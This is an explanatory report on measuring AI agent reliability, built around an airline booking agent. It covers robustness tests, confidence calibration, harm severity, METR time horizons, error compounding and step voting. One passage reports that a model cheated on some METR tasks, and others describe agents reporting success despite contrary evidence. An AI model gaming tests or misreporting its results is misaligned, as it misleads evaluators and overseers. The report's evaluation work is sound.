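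For the erratic agent, by contrast, repeating a task is as informative about average success as running a new one. The airline can't know beforehand which kind of agent it has, so it should spread its runs over as many different requests as it can to estimate the overall failure rate. A few repeats of each request would then show whether the failures are steady or erratic.

Existing tests are small for this purpose. If an agent solved all 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 11%. Even that bound assumes the tasks are a random sample of real requests, which they are not, because they were written to be difficult. Running each task five times gives 130 runs but does not increase the number of tasks.

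Random sampling also requires a known population of requests. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance of working without failure under stated conditions and for a known pattern of demands. They argue that agents in general have no such pattern, because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. A bounded workflow partly solves this problem, because the airline can draw 300 requests within its set limits from its own records, in the same proportions as customers make them.

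That sample would support a claim about requests overall, but not about each kind of request. If only 3% of requests involve a refund above $100, the sample would contain about nine of them. Even if the agent handled all nine correctly, its error rate on these refunds could still be as high as 28%. The airline would need about 300 large refunds, all handled correctly, to show that the agent gets fewer than 1% of them wrong.

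The tasks an agent faces can also change over time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka originally scored their agents' programs on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting version. More runs on the 2006 data would have made the original estimate more precise without revealing the drop. An airline that changes its fares or rules has the same problem, and needs to test its agent on new requests as well as over more runs.

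## Testing reworded requests, tool faults, stated confidence and the severity of errors

Rabanser and colleagues test how an agent copes with new wording or a failed tool, whether it can tell its good runs from its bad ones, and how much damage the bad ones do. Repeated runs of the same request don't show any of this. An airline could copy most of their method.

### The Princeton protocol

The Princeton researchers first run each task five times under normal conditions, which gives a baseline success rate. They then add four tests.

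1. Reworded requests. GPT-4o writes five versions of each task's instructions in the style of a hurried customer, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In τ-bench, the model that plays the customer also receives an instruction to keep up the style for the rest of the conversation.

2. Tool faults. Software between the agent and its tools makes each call go wrong with probability 0.2. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, "too many requests" errors 20% and network failures 15%. The rest are incomplete, garbled or empty results.

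3. Changed data formats and tool interfaces. The agent gets the same information in a different form. For example, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the inputs to the tools have new names. The software translates the agent's calls back before running them, so the database works as before.

4. Stated confidence. After each run, the agent rereads the whole conversation and gives a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is that it succeeded. The researchers chose this method because companies that rent a leading model usually can't see its internal probabilities.

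The fault test is milder than the figure of 0.2 suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 of its calls, or about 2.1%. In a conversation with ten tool calls, it has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault. Most agents scored close to the maximum on this test, perhaps partly because of the retries.

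*ToolMisuseBench* (2026) sets its tool faults in advance so that testers can replay them exactly, which makes it easier to compare two agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) covers repeated tasks, reworded requests and tool faults, and argues that testing each separately is incomplete. For example, an airline agent might handle a vague request or a timeout but fail when both occur in one conversation.

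### Checking that a rewording keeps the task the same

A rewording is useful only if it leaves the task unchanged. The only filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removes stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters, and some of their examples may not meet this condition. One GAIA question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version includes the fact that the tower is in France and names Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In an airline example, from a stronger setting than the main tests use, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total". An agent could reasonably take these for hand luggage and make a different booking.

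Changed formats need the same check. At the strongest setting, which the main tests also don't use, the label for basic economy becomes "Y". Airlines usually use that letter for full-fare economy, so an agent that knew this could apply the wrong rules.

Having a second model approve the rewordings may not be enough. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of instructions for robots, accepted a rewording only if a model judged it equivalent and it passed a similarity check. A single researcher then checked 240 of the accepted rewordings by hand and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task, though removing those 78 made little difference to the study's results. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people checked 328 rewordings and 97.3% passed. Evidently either the quality of rewordings or the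 strictness of checkers varies a lot.

The airline could have two or three people check a sample of the reworded requests before they see any of the agent's results. They should ask whether the same final database and the same facts told to the customer would be correct for both the original and the reworded request. In *AgentDiff* (2026), a model applies a similar rule and accepts a rewording if correct solutions give the same answer. The Paris question would pass that rule, so the checkers should also ask whether the rewording gives the agent part of the solution.

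### Faults that look like valid results

Most of the Princeton faults come with an error message. A wrong fare that looks right is harder for an agent to catch. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two cases in 1,920 runs with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. The six models are small or old by current standards, so the gap between the two cases is more informative than the exact percentages.

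*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added a fault to τ-bench's airline tasks in which the tool reports that it has changed a booking but never saves the change. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have ignored the evidence or may not have seen it yet. Across four kinds of fault, He and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs. The airline could fix late checks by requiring the agent to look up every changed booking before it replies, but that wouldn't help if the agent saw the unchanged booking and still reported success.

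### What the robustness ratio hides

Rabanser and colleagues score each kind of change by comparing success rates:

robustness = min(success rate after the change / baseline success rate, 1)

The minimum caps the score at 1. Some invented results show what the score leaves out.

| Baseline success | Success after the change | Ratio | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
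| 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The first two agents get the same score, although the change makes one lose eight successes in every 100 runs and the other only one. The third agent gets a perfect score despite failing nine times out of ten. Low baselines also make the score unstable. If an agent solves two of τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks, one more failure halves its robustness score.

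In the last row, the cap hides an improvement that should be checked, because the rewordings may have given away answers. The cap also pulls the average score below 1 when a change has no real effect. By chance, an agent will sometimes do slightly better after such a change and sometimes slightly worse, and the cap lowers scores above 1 to 1 but leaves scores below 1 as they are.

The ratio also compares only totals, so an agent that fails five tasks it used to solve and solves five it used to fail scores 1. The airline should report both success rates and the number of tasks that changed in each direction, and compare that number with the changes between two normal runs. In Kraishan's tests, two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout the figure was 59.6%, which was within ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9%.

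### Three measures of stated confidence

An agent's confidence could help the airline decide which runs a clerk should check. Suppose two agents handle the same ten requests and succeed on the same seven.

| Request | Result | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 95% | 70% |
| 2 | Success | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | Failure | 45% | 70% |
| 4 | Success | 75% | 70% |
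| 5 | Success | 95% | 70% |
| 6 | Failure | 75% | 70% |
| 7 | Success | 95% | 70% |
| 8 | Failure | 45% | 70% |
| 9 | Success | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | Success | 95% | 70% |

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual success. Testers sort the runs into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each band, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of runs. Agent A succeeds on all five runs at 95%, two of the three at 75%, and neither of the two at 45%. Its gaps are 0.05, 0.083 and 0.45, so its calibration error is

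0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.14

Agent B's stated confidence is 70% on every run, and it succeeds on 70% of runs, so its calibration error is 0. Calibration error can depend on the width of the confidence bands. If all ten runs were in one band, Agent A's average confidence would be 79%, and its error would fall to 0.09.

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. For Agent A, the success has the higher confidence in 19 pairs and ties in two, so its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. Every pair is a tie for Agent B, which gets 0.5, the same as guessing. (The formula printed in the Princeton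 paper gives no credit for ties and would give Agent B 0. Princeton University counts them as half on its methods page.)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. Agent A's score is 0.11 and Agent B's is 0.21. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the Brier score and the calibration error from 1, so that higher numbers are better on all their measures.

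Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find its mistakes. A clerk who checked the five runs where Agent A's confidence was below 80% would catch all three failures. With Agent B, the clerk would have to pick five runs at random and catch 1.5 failures on average.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like Agent B. GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. On average it predicted a 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the solutions worked. Rescaling its predictions cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling couldn't improve the AUROC, which was only 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70), because it keeps the predictions in the same order.

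The timing of the question also matters, because an airline that asks for the agent's confidence after the run may already have paid the refund. Kaddour and colleagues got a slightly higher AUROC, 0.62, by asking before the work began, although the difference could be chance. Asking partway through may be less useful. In the long tasks studied in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents were 77% confident on average at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The airline would have to test this on its own agent, because discrimination varies widely. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reported AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93 across eight models and several kinds of self-assessment.

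### Whether the measures are independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of raw accuracy (the average success rate). One simple test of this claim is an agent that always says it is 90% confident.

| Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

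The agent's stated confidence identifies its mistakes no better in the last row than in the first. Calibration error and Brier score improve only because the agent succeeds more often.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts, which explains why. The first part measures miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted, measures how well the agent's stated confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. The third is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Agent A's score is 0.04 for miscalibration, minus 0.14 for separating its runs, plus 0.21 for its success rate, which gives 0.11. At a success rate of 90%, the third part would be 0.09 instead of 0.21, whatever confidence the agent stated.

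The Princeton claim is right in the weaker sense that accuracy doesn't determine the scores, since Agents A and B succeed equally often but have very different Brier scores. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate agent is trivially well calibrated, but they treat this as a problem only at the limit of perfect accuracy. The table shows the effect well below that limit. The effect matters because the predictability part of their overall reliability score, a third of the total, consists of the Brier score alone. A rise in that part is weak evidence of better self-assessment unless the agents being compared have similar success rates or the AUROC rises too.

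### How often an agent does harm, and how much

A failed run may cost the airline nothing, or it may destroy a customer's records. To capture the difference, Rabanser and colleagues check each run against a list of rules. For τ-bench, these cover customers' personal data, changes nobody authorised, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and customers who talk the agent into breaking policy. The violation rate is the share of runs that break at least one rule. Each such run gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, set by its worst violation. Multiplying the rate by the average severity gives the expected harm:

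expected harm = violation rate × average severity of the runs with a violation

Suppose one airline agent gets a refund wrong by a few dollars in 8% of runs, with a severity of 0.25, and another deletes a customer's records in 2% of runs, with a severity of 1. The expected harm is 0.02 for both, but no airline would regard them as equally safe. The weights treat the deletion as only four times as bad as the refund error, when it could easily be thousands of times more expensive. If the second agent deleted records in just one run in 1,000, its expected harm would be 0.001, a twentieth of the first agent's, and a test of 300 runs would have a 74% chance of including no deletions.

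Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because the average would hide rare disasters. Suppose both agents average 0.80 on consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is 1 minus expected harm, so it would be 0.98 for the agent with the refund errors and 0.999 for the one that deletes records once in 1,000 runs. Adding safety as a fourth equal part would raise their overall scores to 0.845 and 0.850, so the agent that deletes records would rank higher. The researchers say users should treat safety as a hard constraint instead.

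Reporting safety separately solves only part of the problem, because expected harm is still an average. The airline should also count violations at each level of severity and set a separate limit for the worst. For deleted records, that limit might be zero.

### How far to trust a model's judgement of severity

The Princeton severity scores come from GPT-4o, which reads the record of each run and rates every error from 0 to 10. The researchers convert these ratings into the three weights in a way that makes errors look milder. In GPT-4o's instructions, 3.5 to 5.5 is "medium" and 6 to 8 is "high", but the conversion counts the first range as low and the second as medium. An exposure of personal data, which is high in the instructions, would normally get the medium weight of 0.5. The finding that most violations were of low to moderate severity may partly reflect this conversion.

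The evidence on model judges in general is mixed. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a model and several people decide whether chatbot replies broke a rule. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 between the model and people and 0.76 between people. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people scored the severity of 80 samples from 1 to 5, and the models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

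Other results for model judges are less encouraging. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, a model's severity ratings matched experts' verdicts of harmful or harmless 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Simple agreement can look high when most cases belong to the same category. If 95% of runs are harmless, a judge that calls every run harmless is right 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Kraishan's judge had a kappa of 0.69 with a person on a yes-or-no question, but 0.47 when it had to choose among three categories. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges struggled when they had to follow all of an agent's actions through a long log. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that verdicts often changed when researchers reworded the judges' instructions.

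The airline should therefore test its judge before relying on it. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) offers a sensible procedure, in which three experts grade the same runs using exactly the information the judge had, but without seeing its verdicts.

Even a good judge is unreliable for counting rare, severe errors. Suppose it wrongly reports a deletion in 2% of harmless runs, and the agent really deletes records once in 1,000 runs. The judge would report about 21 deletions in 1,000 runs, 20 of them false. A person could review those 21 runs and find the real deletion, but only if the judge hadn't missed it. The airline can avoid this problem for deletions by using ordinary code to compare the database before and after each run, but that comparison won't catch an agent that tells a caller about another customer's trip.

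## Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer

If an airline agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds on a ten-step request 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the time. On a 100-step request, it succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time. Cutting the error rate to one step in 1,000 raises the success rate on the 100-step request to 90%.

The calculation assumes that every step must succeed, that all steps have the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real jobs often don't meet these assumptions, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine jobs in ten but gets 10% of its steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step jobs because its errors are concentrated in a few of them. If the agent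 instead spreads its errors evenly but notices and repairs half of them, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. Some mistakes are harder to repair than others. The agent can repeat a bad flight search, but it may not be able to recover a cancelled seat that another customer has since bought.

Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe early tool-using agents as so fragile that one failed call or uncorrected error could derail everything that followed. Testers therefore have to measure how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

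### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing tasks, since one agent may need three tool calls for a task that takes another agent 30. The evaluator METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this approach, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR applies it. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times.

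METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so β was about 1.

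A long list of short jobs does not count as a long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Similarly, an agent that processes 1,000 unrelated refunds overnight has completed only short tasks. Rebooking a tour group through three cities might qualify as a long task, because each flight limits the choice of the next.

A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

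### The latest horizons and their uncertainty

Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide mostly because there are too few tasks hard enough to challenge the model.

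That shortage lasted through the first half of 2026. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. But only five take 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

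In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of seven months. The new tasks ease the shortage of long tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a timed task. The new tasks may also soon be too short, since horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year.

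The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%.

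Equal proportional increases in an agent's time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from data, rather than assuming, how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. An agent whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

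The horizons also come from unusually tidy work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with what OpenAI and Google report about their staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the internal horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from another capability index instead of testing the same models on METR's tasks. Even so, an airline would be unwise to use METR's chart to forecast how its own agent will perform.

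### Ord's half-life

METR's curve describes how success falls without explaining why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. If it has a constant value λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

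S(t) = e^(−λt)

The half-life T is the length at which this chance is one half, so the formula can also be written as

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Each additional half-life of task length halves the chance of success, so doubling a task's length squares that chance. An agent with a half-life of eight hours has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work in which both days must go right.

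The half-life is the 50% horizon, and the formula gives the horizon for any other required success rate p as the half-life multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). The horizon for 80% success is 0.32 of the half-life, falling to about one seventh for 90%, one seventieth for 99%, and one seven-hundredth for 99.9%.

By the same arithmetic, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is nearly four years with the original seven-month doubling time and less than two years with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

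A task made of many small parts, all of which must succeed, would produce such a curve, so Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The evidence for the fit was modest. Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, despite having one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with a measured 15 minutes.

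The constant-hazard model fit human performance poorly. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that take 12 hours. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the data may have mixed people of different ability.

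### Whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on

Ord soon had reason to revise the model. Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong.

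The revision matters most for organisations that need high reliability. The table compares what the two curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success required | Longest task, constant rate | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

Both columns are estimates, not measurements. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. The data include too few very short tasks to show which estimate is right. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon for that reason, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort it.

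It is also doubtful that failure becomes less likely as an agent works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 40% chance for a hard one. It completes 65% of one-hour tasks and 48.5% of two-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate based on the first figure would predict 0.65², or 42%, for the second. The hazard rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

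Repeated runs help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, and hard tasks are equally common at every length, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. When Zhao reanalysed METR's newer data, two runs of a task both succeeded clearly more often than one run of a task twice as long for nine of the ten leading models. This suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of Hamilton's reading. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the difference was no longer clear for any of the ten models.

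### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao's reanalysis, like Ord's model, treats the first hour of a long task as equivalent to a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72% when the chain continued to 48. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the chain was extended to 96.

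Most of the effect in the first model came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. Such lists are very different from an airline's booking system, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a tester can't assume that an agent's error rate on short requests will hold within long ones. Zhao suggests recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. For the airline agent, a checkpoint could be when it has identified the right booking.

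An agent's earlier mistakes can also lower its accuracy on later steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words, each with a number. On every turn it got some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn.

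Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. The growing length of the record could have caused part of this drop, so Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial records of equal length with different shares of wrong answers and measured accuracy on a later turn. The model made more errors on that turn when the record contained more errors. They call this effect "self-conditioning". A language model continues the text it is given, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake a more likely continuation. Using a larger model did not remove the effect.

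With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy no longer depended on the errors in the record. Without reasoning, even very large models could chain only a handful of additions in one turn, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed more than 1,000. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

This result removes one cause of compounding errors but not all of them. Both of Zhao's models were reasoning models, and both got worse on the same steps when the task was longer. The running total was also easier to keep accurate than most records. If an airline agent writes down the wrong fare class at step 3, careful reasoning from that record at step 7 will lead it to the wrong refund. Agents that run a business for weeks have far more time to accumulate such false records.

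Restarting from a correct record can help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the true result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about its level on a short chain. The airline's software could likewise fetch the booking again before each important action, so that the agent doesn't depend on what it wrote earlier.

### Voting on each step

Checking each step before the next one begins changes the original sum. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, and the scaffold asks for three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong:

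3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The error rate falls from 1% to 0.03%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) applied this to a much longer task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A majority of three would fail at this length, since an error rate of 0.03% still means about 300 wrong moves.

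The researchers gave each move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so its input never included a long record of earlier moves. They repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because such replies were more likely to be wrong. The system completed every move correctly.

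If p is the chance that one attempt is right, and all wrong attempts agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer is first to get k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies the formulas to an agent with a 1% error rate.

| Method | Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% | 37% | Almost zero |
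| Majority of three | 0.03% | 97% | Almost zero |
| First answer three votes ahead | 0.0001% | 99.99% | 34% |

With a 0.2% error rate, the last method would complete the million steps about 99% of the time. The first three attempts usually agree, so it needs only slightly more than three attempts per step on average. When single attempts are 99% accurate, increasing the required lead by one vote divides the remaining error rate by about 100, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

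The puzzle suited the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step had exactly one right answer, and the model had all the information it needed. The experiment shows that unreliable steps can be combined into a reliable process, but it doesn't show how many real jobs can be broken down this way.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. Suppose half of the airline agent's 1% error rate comes from a refund rule that the model always misreads. All three attempts will then make the same mistake, so the majority answer will be wrong. The error rate falls only to about 0.5%, and success over 100 steps reaches 60% instead of 97%. Shared errors may be one reason why majority voting improved Mehta's document-search agents by at most two points. Using models from different companies could help, but only where they don't make the same mistakes.

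The vote has to come before the agent acts. The airline's scaffold could have the model propose three tool calls and send one only if at least two match. This works for a reservation number or a refund amount, but it works poorly for a message to an upset customer, because three good replies may have hardly a sentence in common.

### Mathematics checked by computer

A checker that works differently from the agent avoids the problem of shared errors. One such checker is Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer verifies every step. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes an early case. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof-writing system, Aristotle, solved a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. A person passed material between the two systems, which produced a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan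 then rewrote it in ordinary mathematical language. Agents have since written far longer proofs that Lean has checked.

Unlike voting, this kind of checking doesn't need an agent that is usually right. If half of an agent's attempts at a step are wrong and the checker rejects all of those, the agent can try again, and 100 steps take about 200 attempts on average. Mistakes add time and expense but don't make the result wrong. An agent that never finds a valid step gets stuck, but it doesn't produce a false proof.

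Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check whether that statement is the question somebody meant to ask. Erdős's original wording was unclear, and people had to work out which version of the question was worth answering.

The airline's own checks have the same limit. Ordinary code can reject a wrong refund as often as necessary, but if the written policy is ambiguous, the code enforces whichever reading its programmer chose.

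For some tasks, code can check almost none of the work. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new AI tests for METR's researchers to use. The staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. More attempts alone would not have helped METR, because someone would still have had to recognise a good design.

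## Testing agents that keep memory and run for weeks

Most agent tests end when the task ends. Zhang and colleagues describe a shift towards checking whether an agent has reached the intended final state, but an agent that runs continuously never reaches one. Suppose the airline deploys the self-starting agent, which looks for cancelled flights every hour, rebooks passengers and keeps notes from week to week. Its work never finishes, but a tester can still check whether it handled Tuesday's cancellations correctly.

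The agent's earlier work also becomes part of each new task. A month of work doesn't fit in a context window, so the scaffold has to delete old messages or replace them with a summary, and the agent has to look up everything else in its notes. A summary can leave out a passenger's request for a wheelchair. A note can be wrong from the start, or become wrong when the airline changes a fare rule. If an instruction is lost, the agent carries on as though nobody had given it, and Vinay (2025) points out in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that lost text triggers no error message.

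### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Some problems start long before the context window is full. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions from existing tests into pieces. A second model, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. In one original question, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers later.

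Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average success fell from 90% when models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. Success dropped even in two-turn conversations. Laban and colleagues divided the loss into a fall in aptitude, which is how well a model does in its best conversations, and a rise in unreliability, which is the gap between its best and worst ones. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, according to *SeDT* (2026), a later paper on the same problem. After changes of that size, a model that had scored 95 at its best and 70 at its worst would score about 80 and 27.

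The models tended to propose full answers too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those answers even after the user supplied the facts. An airline agent could similarly quote a refund before learning that the customer paid with a voucher.

The test was generous in one respect, because the models could make several attempts at a split instruction, with the conversation ending as soon as any answer was right, but only one at a whole instruction. However, the simulated user kept revealing pieces after a wrong guess, whereas a real customer might object straight away.

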